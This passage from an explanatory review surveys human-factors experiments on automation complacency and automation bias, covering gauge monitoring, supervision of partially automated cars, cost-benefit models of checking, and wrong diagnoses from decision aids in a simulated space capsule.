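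Steering, managing fuel and watching gauges are three tasks in the 1993 design, but a pilot could reasonably call them one task, flying the aircraft. If the misses depend on whether the parts of a job compete for attention, a job with enough parts could produce the same misses even if everyone would call it a single task.

Phillips and Madhavan, in *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, compared one task with two in a different setting. Eighty-one students looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, helped by an aid that indicated whether it had detected one and was right 70% of the time. In one half of the experiment, the students also had to count words, sounds or symbols while they searched.

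The second task made little difference to how often students agreed with the aid. When the aid reported a knife, students in the four groups agreed 58% to 74% of the time without a second task and 65% to 72% of the time with one. Agreement rose in three groups and fell in the fourth, but the evidence that the second task affected the groups differently was borderline (p = 0.054).

The students' agreement with the aid when they had no second task is more striking. Only 20% of the bags contained a knife, so an aid that errs equally often on both kinds of bag would raise about 28 correct alarms and 48 false ones in 200 bags. Students agreed with an average of 66% of alarms across the groups, or about 50 of the 76. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have accepted about 22 of the false ones, or nearly half. These may not all be automation-induced errors, because there is no score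 for the same students on the same bags without the aid, and each image was on the screen for only three seconds. Still, the result doesn't suggest that people stop following a poor aid when they have no other task.

### Training and a short return to manual control

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, review experiments that used the same three tasks to test whether practice frees up attention for the gauges. Complacency was no lower after 60 minutes of manual training than after 30. Longer training with the automation didn't reduce it, and neither did feedback on performance. Because all of these experiments kept the three tasks, they can show that complacency is hard to reduce under multi-task conditions, but not that it is limited to those conditions.

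A larger experiment by Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 nonpilots at three levels of constant reliability and found greater complacency when reliability was high. This is better evidence than the earlier finding that the level made no difference, because the experiment had 20 times as many people as each constant-reliability group in the 1992 report. People with the highly reliable automation monitored badly, yet they reported a lower workload after the session than before it. Similarly, the medical students who missed prescribing errors had reported a lower load than those who missed none. Complacency in a multi-task condition evidently doesn't require people to feel overloaded.

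A short period of manual monitoring did help. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which the routine had a constant reliability of 87.5%. After the first 40 minutes, one group had to monitor the gauges without automation for ten minutes. Another group had to do so only if they had caught fewer than 55% of the failures so far, and a comparison group kept the automation throughout. The three groups had performed about equally well before this, but afterward the people who had returned to manual monitoring caught more failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, likewise found that both ways of scheduling the manual period improved later monitoring.

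These people monitored better even though they returned to the same three tasks and the same automation. The 1992 experiment provided similar evidence when the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with constant reliability improved but still did not catch up with the others, although everyone now had the same work. Recent experience with an aid, as well as the number of tasks, thus affects how well people monitor it.

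### Army aviators on the same battery

Researchers still use the task battery. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army report, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The Army's version of the battery includes the communications task. The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each, always with all four tasks to do. Automation was available for every task, with a reliability of 70% or 90%, and the aviators could turn it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped.

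Aviators who kept the automation on for ten percentage points more of the time scored about one point higher on the task. Using it did not make the work feel easier. Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was higher. They used the 70% and 90% reliable automation about equally, and their stated trust in it did not predict how much they used it.

This is evidence that busy people accept more help from automation, but not that they check it less. Ranes and colleagues define "reliance" as the time the automation was on, and an aviator could leave it on for the whole trial while watching it closely. They did not report how many automation failures the aviators missed. They recorded eye movements, which might have shown how closely the aviators checked the automation, but left them out of the analysis.

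The experiment had no single-task condition either, so it can't show whether the same aviators would have behaved differently with only one task. Even if it had counted missed failures, its five-minute trials would probably have been too short to reproduce the 1993 effect, which was not yet significant after ten minutes.

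## Watching for one rare failure in a simulator and in an automated car

At its more reliable setting, the gauge routine in the 1993 experiments missed two of every 16 malfunctions, a failure rate of 12.5%. That is 12 failures an hour. No airline would keep such a system, and critics object that the results are weak evidence about real automation, which may work for months without failing.

The objection matters less for the people who had three tasks. Frequent failures gave them good reason to watch the gauges, yet with constant reliability they still missed two-thirds of the failures. Rarer failures would hardly have made them watch more closely. The objection is stronger against the near-perfect score of the people who had only the gauges. A failure every five minutes reminded them that the automation needed watching and broke up the monotony. If failures had been months apart, they might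 have stopped looking too.

Rare failures are hard to study because experiments with realistic failure rates tend to yield few data points per person. A participant who meets only one failure provides a single hit or miss, rather than the detection rate that 12 failures would provide. Repeating the session is of limited help, because anyone who caught the first failure now knows that the system can fail.

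### One failure in thirty minutes

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested 36 students in three groups. One group did the three tasks from the 1993 experiments, with the gauges automated. Another had only the automated gauges. The third also had a single task, a much simpler visual judgment of size. Each 30-minute session contained one automation failure. Everyone first practiced for five minutes without automation, and their detection rate during that practice serves as the baseline.

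| Group | Caught in manual practice | Caught under automation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | 83% | 58% | 25 points |
| Gauges only | 100% | 88% | 12 points (not significant) |
| Size judgment only | 83% | 42% | 41 points |

In the group with three tasks and the group with the size judgment, more people caught a failure that came in the first ten minutes than one that came in the last ten. People who had only the gauges did about equally well at both times.

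The people with three tasks did worse than the people with only the gauges, as in 1993, so the earlier result does not depend on a high failure rate. But the largest drop in performance came in a single task, where people who only had to judge sizes missed more than half of the failures when the automation took over. If complacency needed competing tasks, their performance should have barely dropped.

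### Whether automation caused the largest drop

Five minutes of practice is a poor baseline for a 30-minute watch. Signals are easier to miss late in a long watch and when they are rare, with or without an aid. The practice was too short to measure how well the same people would have done by hand after 25 minutes, and even one malfunction in five minutes is six times as frequent as one in thirty. The right comparison would be a group that made the same judgments of size by hand for 30 minutes with one event to catch, but none of the three groups did that.

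The timing of the misses also suggests an ordinary vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth made this effect well known in the 1940s with a task that involved no automation, in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements. Thackray and Touchstone's unaided students probably showed it too, since a monotonous size judgment is close to the classic laboratory task for producing the decrement.

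The size task gives a further reason to doubt that the students had come to rely on an aid, because its "automation" was only an instruction. Students in the gauge groups could see a routine correcting malfunctions, but those judging sizes had no working aid whose successes could make them complacent. Being told that a machine is in charge may be enough to make people less careful. If so, the drop would still count as automation-induced, but it would come from people's beliefs about their role rather than from experience with a reliable system.

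The groups were also small, with about 12 people each. A score of 88% is impossible if 12 people each face one failure, so the figures probably pool two sessions per person, which would make them 14, 21 and 10 detections out of 24. If so, only four detections separate the three-task group from the size-judgment group. The margin of error on that difference is about 28 percentage points, even ignoring the uncertainty in the practice scores, so the experiment can't show that the simple task was the worst of the three.

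The gauges-only result is also too imprecise to show that people with one task monitor automation very well. Three misses in 24 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3%, which would support that claim, to 32%, which would be a serious problem in a cockpit. The 12-point drop is also not reliably smaller than the 25-point drop with three tasks.

The 1996 experiment undermines the idea that people will catch rare events if they have nothing else to do. It gives much weaker evidence that automation causes the misses in a single task, because the one single-task group with a working aid did fairly well.

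### Reliable systems and harder displays

In two further studies, reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and recorded whether they detected the one automation failure in three sessions. The more reliable the system was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. At realistic levels of reliability, monitoring was severely impaired. This answers the failure-rate objection, at least for people with a manual task, because a 12.5% failure rate probably makes the problem look smaller than it is.

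Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system. Tiredness within one long watch is a weaker explanation for this decline, because the experience built up over separate sessions. The decline fits the idea that people check a system less as they see it work, although they may also have become bored with the displays.

Bailey and Scerbo's other main finding is that people monitored the more cognitively demanding displays worse. This seems to conflict with Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 result, in which the simplest task had the lowest detection rate. But Molloy and Parasuraman compared unrelated tasks, while Bailey and Scerbo compared displays within the same kind of job. Bailey and Scerbo's result is therefore the better guide to what happens when an aid's output becomes harder to check.

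The lower scores on the demanding displays suggest that the gauges-only groups of 1993 and 1996 did well partly because a shifted pointer is so easy to see. A lower score is not by itself evidence of a larger automation-induced error, however. Bailey and Scerbo's participants always had an aircraft to fly, so their studies can't show how well people supervise a complicated system when that is their only task.

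### Drivers who only supervise

Many new cars are *partially automated*, which means they control their own speed and stay in their lane while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully automated). A driver who follows the instructions has only one job, which is to supervise the car.

An early simulator experiment by de Waard and colleagues (1999) tested a situation similar to the single rare failure in the 1996 study. Twenty people rode in a simulated car on an automated highway, some of the time in a tightly spaced line of vehicles. At one point the automation failed, and the driver had to take control of the speed to avoid ending up 10 centimeters behind the car in front. Only half did so. Drivers reported less mental effort when the car was automated, and physiological measurements also showed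 lower arousal, so heavy workload does not explain why half failed to take control.

It is less clear that the other half failed to notice. In one condition the cars normally traveled a quarter of a second apart, and a driver used to such gaps might have seen the distance shrinking and assumed that the system was working as intended. De Waard and colleagues recommended that automation make its status clear and its failures obvious, which would address that kind of mistake. This failure has no exact counterpart in unaided driving, because the driver of an ordinary car controls the gap. It is reasonable to assume that few drivers would let it shrink to 10 centimeters, but any estimate of the size of the automation-induced error depends on that assumption.

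Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, studied longer drives, in which people supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to the ones they did detect. They rated the work as demanding and stressful, although it was their only task.

The same researchers made the monitoring easier or harder in a follow-up experiment published in 2019. Sixty drivers rode along a straight, foggy road at 60 miles an hour in a car that kept its own speed and lane position. Every two or four seconds they passed a vehicle stopped at an intersection, and they had to press a button if it stuck out about 40 centimeters into their lane. They had a third of a second to see it. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out this far.

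According to Rice Magazine, drivers caught at best close to 88% of the hazards even in the first ten minutes. Most of the later decline came between the first and second ten minutes. Drivers caught fewer hazards when vehicles appeared every two seconds instead of every four, and also when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next vehicle would appear on. They had only one task, but its workload was high, with ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration all above the midpoint of the scale.

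Drivers missed more hazards in the harder versions but did not rate those versions as more demanding. The students in Thackray and Touchstone's study also did not notice that they had slowed down. Someone supervising a car may have little sense of how much they are missing.

People may press a button less often because they have become more reluctant to press, even if they see the danger as well as before. Drivers in the 2019 experiment probably did become somewhat more reluctant. The practice drive had about twice the proportion of hazards, so they may have started out too ready to press, and their false alarms fell along with their detections. But their measured ability to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones also declined, which reluctance alone would not cause.

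These experiments are less like real driving than they appear. Drivers in the 2019 study met 32 or 64 hazards in 40 minutes. That is 48 or 96 an hour, four or eight times the failure rate that critics found unrealistic in the 1993 study. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving. They also found that instructions and conditions in simulators differ greatly from those on real roads. The steep declines in the simulators may therefore not carry over to a driver who meets one failure a year.

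### Too much to do or too little

Researchers disagree about why vigilance falls. Some think sustained watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can recover it (the *overload* account). Others think people have so little to do that their minds wander (the *underload* account). In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) favor the underload account for partially automated driving, where a monotonous highway demands very little of the driver.

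If overload is the problem, a second task should make monitoring worse, but if underload is the problem, a modest second task might improve monitoring by keeping the driver alert. In that case, the multi-task view would be wrong about the direction of the effect, at least on a quiet road.

Greenlee and colleagues interpreted their 2019 results as overload, because drivers did worse when they had more vehicles to inspect. But the overload theory is meant to explain the decline over time, and that decline did not differ significantly between the easy and hard versions. It ranged from 6% in the easiest version to 20% in the hardest, which is consistent with overload, but with 15 people per version the difference could be chance. Whether or not overload explains the decline, monitoring can deteriorate without a competing task.

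Neither account requires automation, though. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) note in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* that earlier researchers had found declining detection during manual driving too. Nobody drove manually in the 2018 and 2019 experiments, so there is no baseline for comparison, and the decline can't be attributed to automation.

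### The same road with and without automation

Greenlee and colleagues later added a comparison with manual driving. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), people did the same 40-minute hazard task in a manual or a partially automated car. The title gives the main conclusion, but two later papers summarize the details differently. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that detections fell over time in both groups, while *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports that the manual drivers' performance did not change. Both report that only the drivers of the automated car gave more false alarms over time and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles.

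Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, report no significant overall difference in hazard perception between the two modes. The effect of automation was therefore a faster decline in performance, which showed up more in drivers confusing safe vehicles with dangerous ones than in a large gap in average performance. Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that Biondi and colleagues also found, in a separate experiment with both kinds of driving, that performance on a detection task declined more steeply under partial automation.

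This comparison is unusual because automation reduces the number of tasks. The driver of an automated car only has to look for hazards, while a manual driver also has to steer. In the 1993 experiment, people steered and managed fuel whether or not the gauges were automated. The supervising drivers' hazard detection declined faster than the manual drivers', although it should have stayed better if competing tasks were the whole problem. This is stronger evidence against the strict multi-task view than anything in the 1996 experiment, because the manual baseline covers the same 40 minutes on the same road.

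Complacency may not be the right name for this. In the 2019 version of the task, the drivers knew that the car could not detect dangerously stopped vehicles at all, so they had no hazard detector to trust too much. The 1993 gauge routine, by contrast, corrected most malfunctions, so people could come to depend on it. Automated steering may harm hazard detection by making drivers drowsy or detached, and the resulting errors would still be automation-induced even without misplaced trust.

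Scanlon and colleagues looked for this loss of alertness directly. On a simulated road at night, twenty-eight people each spent an hour driving by hand and an hour in an automated car. The automated car countered gusts of wind, which drivers otherwise had to do themselves. In both hours, they pressed a button whenever a parked car protruded into the lane. With automation, they closed their eyes more, and their brain activity showed more of the patterns associated with fatigue. Workload was also lower with automation, at 7.0 on a 20-point scale compared with 8.2.

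Drivers were about as accurate with automation (98.8%) as when driving by hand (98.9%). Response times gave only a hint that performance declined over time with automation. Drivers responded a little faster with automation in the first 20 minutes and then slowed to the manual level, but none of the differences within a single ten-minute period was significant.

A likely reason is that the hazards were too easy. Each parked car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the 2019 experiment, so a driver could look away briefly and still see it. The same ceiling effect complicates the 1993 gauges-only result. The accuracy score may also understate the misses. If it counts safe cars correctly ignored, someone who never pressed the button would score at least 85%, and an overall error rate of 1.2% could mean that drivers missed up to about a tenth of the hazards. Even so,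 the scores were almost identical in the two conditions. Evidently, an hour of supervision can make people sleepier without making them miss more, provided each check is easy and they have time to make it.

### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Lee and colleagues measured driving responses instead of button presses. Forty-eight drivers each made four trips of about nine minutes through a simulated town, two driving manually and two in an automated car that let them take their hands off the wheel. About once a minute, they met a hazard or potential hazard, such as a pedestrian who walked up to the road and either stepped out or stopped at the curb. The experimenters told them the car could not detect or respond to hazards.

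Eye tracking showed that drivers first looked at the actual hazards equally early with and without automation, but they responded later with automation. When driving by hand, they first responded to a pedestrian crossing from the left about 0.6 seconds before the pedestrian became an actual hazard. When the car was automated, they first responded about 0.4 seconds after. Automation delayed their response by about 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right and by about one second for an oncoming car that turned across their path. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 9 to 14 meters during such delays.

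The delay can be attributed to automation because there was an unaided baseline for comparison, and the drives were too short for a vigilance decrement to explain much of it. The drivers had no second task. The result resembles the slow response to the early failure in Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 experiment, but here eye movements help narrow down the cause by showing that the drivers had not stopped looking at the road.

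Some of the delay may come from how the automated car worked rather than from a lapse by the driver. A manual driver can slow down as a precaution, and the manual drivers were more likely to respond to pedestrians who never stepped out. In the automated car, braking switched the system off, and the experimenters had asked drivers to keep it on as much as possible, so a driver might sensibly wait to see whether the pedestrian would stop. Drivers also need time to move their hands to the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers responded faster to unannounced failures when their hands were on the wheel.

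The averages leave out trials with no recorded response and trials lost to technical problems. That could matter if automation made drivers miss hazards entirely, but the three actual hazards account for only 18 missing trials out of 576. Lee and colleagues found a delay, and the missing trials could hide only a small number of misses.

### Where attention goes when there is no second task

According to the attention account of the 1993 experiment, people who had only the gauges to monitor kept watching them because they had nothing else to attend to. That may hold for a bare laboratory screen, but drivers have plenty else to look at. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive past billboards showing well-known brand logos, for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with automation, and then gave them a surprise memory test. When the car was automated, drivers were more likely to look at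 the billboards and to recognize them later.

Nobody had asked the drivers to read billboards. Jalal Eddine and colleagues also cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% with automation. Both comparisons have a manual baseline, so it is fair to attribute the change in where people looked to automation. They show that attention can drift from an automated task when no other duty competes for it. They do not measure missed hazards, however, and a driver on an empty, straight road can read a billboard without much danger.

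Drivers may go further with repeated use. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 45 people in total each made five 25-minute trips, a day or two apart, in a simulated automated car. The car handled traffic lights and pedestrians well, but on rare occasions it failed without warning while the display still showed that the system was on. Drivers had a tablet with a quiz and a video player within reach, and a holder for their own phone. The experimenters reminded them before every trip that they had to monitor the car, but also told them to imagine going home after a busy day, make themselves comfortable and behave naturally.

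Enough drivers responded dangerously to the failures that Nkusi and colleagues called the behavior alarming. This happened even though a camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within half a minute. In one of the two experiments, some drivers had also experienced the car reaching its limits, which it announced four seconds in advance. These drivers were better at keeping up their monitoring and at intervening when the car failed. Recent evidence that they were needed seems to have helped both these drivers and the students who briefly returned to monitoring gauges manually.

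Every trip was automated, so the dangerous responses can't be compared with the same drivers' manual driving on the same streets. The experiment also falls between the laboratory single-task and multi-task conditions, because the drivers had one duty but were free to add a quiz or a video, and the car's reliability gave them good reason to think they could do so safely.

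## Whether missing a failure during other tasks is a sensible use of attention

A driver who glances at a quiz while an automated car handles the traffic lights may be making a reasonable choice, since the car has been right nearly every time. The same may be true of the people in the 1993 three-task experiment, who caught only a third of the gauge failures under constant reliability, because every look at the gauges took time from steering. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing such failures does not establish complacency. Someone with several tasks should look only rarely at a part of the system that seldom fails, and will therefore miss an occasional failure even with the best possible strategy. In their view, people are complacent only if they look less often than that strategy requires. Moray repeated the argument in 2003.

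The criticism is partly about blame. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigators use the word, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behavior complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault. Later researchers have adopted at least the wording of their standard, optimal monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring", which assumes that an optimal level exists.

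### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an aid handles a series of events while a person does other work. Checking one event costs the person 1 point on the other tasks, a missed failure costs 50 points, and a check always reveals a failure. If the aid fails on a proportion *p* of events, a check saves 50 × *p* points on average. It is worth making only if

50 × *p* > 1, which means *p* > 2%.

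An aid that fails 12% of the time is well above this threshold. Each check loses 1 point but prevents an average loss of 6, so the person should check everything. With an aid that fails 0.5% of the time, each check prevents an average loss of only a quarter of a point. Over 1,000 events, checking everything would lose 1,000 points, while checking nothing would lose 250 (five missed failures at 50 points each). Checking nothing is therefore the better choice, even though the person misses every failure.

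When the operator has no other tasks, looking at a gauge sacrifices almost nothing. If each look loses the operator 0.01 points, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and even the very reliable aid is worth checking every time.

| | Aid fails 12% of the time | Aid fails 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving per check | 6 points | 0.25 points |
| Several tasks (a check costs 1 point) | Check | Don't check |
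| One task (a check costs 0.01 points) | Check | Check |

We would therefore expect near-perfect monitoring in a single task, because checking the automation takes no attention away from other tasks. We can predict this without assuming that people trust automation more when they are busy or that a second task puts them in a special state of mind.

But checking can take much more effort in other single tasks than it does with the gauges. The tenant who asks a chatbot about pets has nothing else to do, yet checking the answer may mean reading a thirty-page lease. If that effort counts as a loss of 10 points, the threshold is 20%, and most people would reasonably trust a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten. A difficult check may also fail to reveal the mistake, and if it works only half the time, the threshold doubles. So if people do weigh effort against risk in this way, high verification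 complexity should make them skip checks even when they have only one task.

### Whether people look less often than they should

Moray and Inagaki's standard is hard to apply to the 1993 experiments. The relevant figure is the chance that a given look will find a failure, which is lower than the share of malfunctions the routine missed. At 87.5% reliability, there were two failures every ten minutes, each lasting up to ten seconds, so a failure was on the screen for at most 20 seconds in 600, or about 3% of the time. At 56.25% reliability, the maximum was about 12%.

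With the invented penalties of 1 for a look and 50 for a missed failure, looking is worthwhile at both levels of reliability. The best plan is to look about once every ten seconds, just often enough to catch every failure, so someone who catches a third of them is looking far too rarely. But if a missed failure is only 20 times as bad as a look, people with the more reliable routine should ignore the gauges altogether. The experimenters didn't specify how bad a missed failure was, so we can't tell from detection rates alone whether these people were complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

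Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to settle this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* by assigning costs to how people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In their model the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, just as looking every ten seconds is best at both levels in the calculation above. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people whose automation was constant and highly reliable monitored in a more costly way than others but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing trust should make monitoring worse. That is a fair point about the trend, but the costly monitoring still looks like a shortfall by Moray and Inagaki's own test, though its size depends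 on the costs assumed in the model.

Failure rates also don't explain the 1993 difference between constant and varying reliability. The constant routines left people either two or seven failures to catch every ten minutes, and the varying routine left an average of 4.5. If people simply looked more when failures were more common, the varying group should have performed between the two constant groups, but it did far better than both.

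The economic account could still hold if looking at an unpredictable aid is worth more because it also shows how well the aid is currently working. A more troubling possibility is that the constant groups misjudged the failure rate. Missed gauge failures cleared by themselves, so a person who seldom looked had little chance to learn how often the routine failed. Such a person might be dividing attention sensibly, but on the basis of a badly mistaken estimate.

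Much of what looks like a calculated use of attention might instead be habit. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model made of simple linked units that learns from experience. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the different effects of constant and varying reliability, and the benefit of returning control to the person from time to time.

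### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated space capsule

A better test needs a task where researchers can work out exactly which checks a person should make. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin simulated a space capsule's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The person can accept the diagnosis and order that repair, or first check the relevant tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the person clicks on it, so the computer records everything they look at.

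Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis. Simple faults needed two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest needed two readings plus two trial adjustments to the system, to tell apart faults with the same symptoms. Participants were multi-tasking throughout, because they also had two side tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

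In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent a day learning to diagnose faults by hand. The next day, 42 of them used one of three versions of the aid, after a warning that it was not perfect and that they must check its diagnoses. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The error rate was about 36 percentage points higher with the aid, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02, Fisher's exact test). The side tasks can't account for this difference, because the unaided students had them too.

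The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies a lot between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same kind of task in which it was 21%. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, it was 18 of 24, or 75%. Half of the participants had seen the aid miss faults during training, while the others had only been told that it might. Seeing the misses made people check the alarm more and reduced omission errors, but it did not make them check the diagnoses more or reduce commission errors. People seem to have learned that the alarm function in particular was unreliable, which is roughly what they would do if they tracked each function's failures separately.

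Some of the checking in the 2012 experiment also fits the economic account. Students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening nearly all the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement in strategy, since it saved the students effort without losing any information they needed.

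Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one necessary check. Whether they were complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard is debatable, because the necessary checks are those that make a diagnosis certain, and certainty may not be worth the time. A wrong repair order wasted a minute on a useless repair, and finding the real fault took more time, for a total of perhaps two minutes. With one wrong diagnosis in 19, that averages about 6 seconds per fault. Students with an aid took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to order the correct repair, and presumably spent much of that time checking. Full checking may therefore have taken more time than it saved. But in the students' imagined job, a mistake would have worse consequences than a two-minute delay, and the experimenters had told them to check.

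### Looking but not seeing

The other 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis have no such defense. They had already made the effort to open every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

The timing data suggest why. When the readings did not fit, students who caught the mistake spent longer on each one than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual. The students who followed the aid still checked the readings, as their training required, but had stopped taking in what they meant. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The missed aircraft pairs in Thackray and Touchstone's 1988 films may have a similar explanation, though those students had no aid to rely on.

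A second experiment with 88 students tested this more directly. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had followed the aid, five of them after making all the necessary checks. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't give a clear reason for following it. Among the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four had similar trouble remembering.

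These numbers are small, and what people recall after a decision is imperfect evidence of what they noticed before it. A student who had just accepted a diagnosis might misremember a reading as consistent with it. But across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed. In the earlier experiments, though, few of those who had checked everything made the error, so skipped checks are clearly also part of the problem.

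A defender of the economic account could reply that opening a reading takes little effort and thinking about it takes a lot, so these students saved effort on the thinking. This is plausible, but then the account no longer implies that checking is nearly effortless in a single task, because thinking about a reading takes effort even without side tasks.

In the second experiment, half the students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. It makes sense to check more after a failure, since the failure is evidence about the aid. Trust recovered slowly over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses, yet the students went on making about 97% of the necessary checks. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference, which is harder to explain. Students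 who had seen 20 in a row should have had more reason to relax, but five of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 44 who had seen only five in a row.

### What people gained by relying on the aid

If people neglect an aid in order to do their other tasks better, the other tasks should improve. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 experiment allows a fairly direct test, because half of the 80 students did the same three tasks with no aid. According to *Automation*, the students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. For the other half, an aid announced the map and gauge events and told them what to do. The experimenters said the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

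The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these six and students without it missed 3%, so the automation-induced error is 38 percentage points. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. The 65% has no unaided baseline because students without the aid received no instructions, but presumably they would seldom have taken those actions unprompted.

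Students with the aid missed many events without tracking the target significantly better, finding the work easier or reporting less effort. The unaided students watched every gauge and marker with no measurable harm to their steering, so checking must have interfered with it very little. A modest benefit from the aid could have gone undetected with about 40 people in each group, but it is still hard to describe missing those events as a sensible use of attention.

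The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. For someone who believes that an aid misses nearly one event in five, ignoring the instruments is sensible only if missing an event is less than about five times as bad as having to make a check.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the explanations that Skitka and colleagues favored. One is that people take the path of least mental effort. Others are social: people tend to do less when they share a job, even with a computer, and they tend to defer to authority. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they said so after the session and may have been justifying what they had done.

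The space-capsule experiments are more favorable to the economic account. Students with the aid got better at recording carbon dioxide on time while dealing with a fault, and with the most automated version they improved immediately. Unaided students barely changed. The aid clearly freed some attention for this side task, though responses to the icon got no faster. But these results only compare students with and without an aid. To support the economic account, students who checked the aid less would have to do better on the side tasks than those who checked it more, and Manzey and colleagues did not report whether they did. Singh had found no sign of such a trade-off in the gauge experiments.

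### Raising the stakes

People who use their attention sensibly should check more when a mistake matters more to them. In the worked example, making a missed failure twice as bad halves the threshold to 1%. One way to make mistakes matter more is to hold people accountable for their performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with professional pilots in a simulator (*Automation Bias*), and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. That finding came from a later look at the data, and such pilots may be more careful in general. In a 2000 follow-up by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

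The pilots' behavior in an emergency is difficult to reconcile with a sensible weighing of risk and effort. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other signs of fire were available. Afterward, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Checking the other signs would have taken seconds. The study had no unaided baseline, but many pilots are unlikely to have shut down a healthy engine for no reason.

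In another experiment in *Automation*, students also kept following wrong instructions when the experimenters told them they must verify each one. They followed 55% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, and the difference was not significant. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them lowered the figure to 43% but had no effect on omission errors. Adding a second crew member, who shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems, did not reduce either kind of error.

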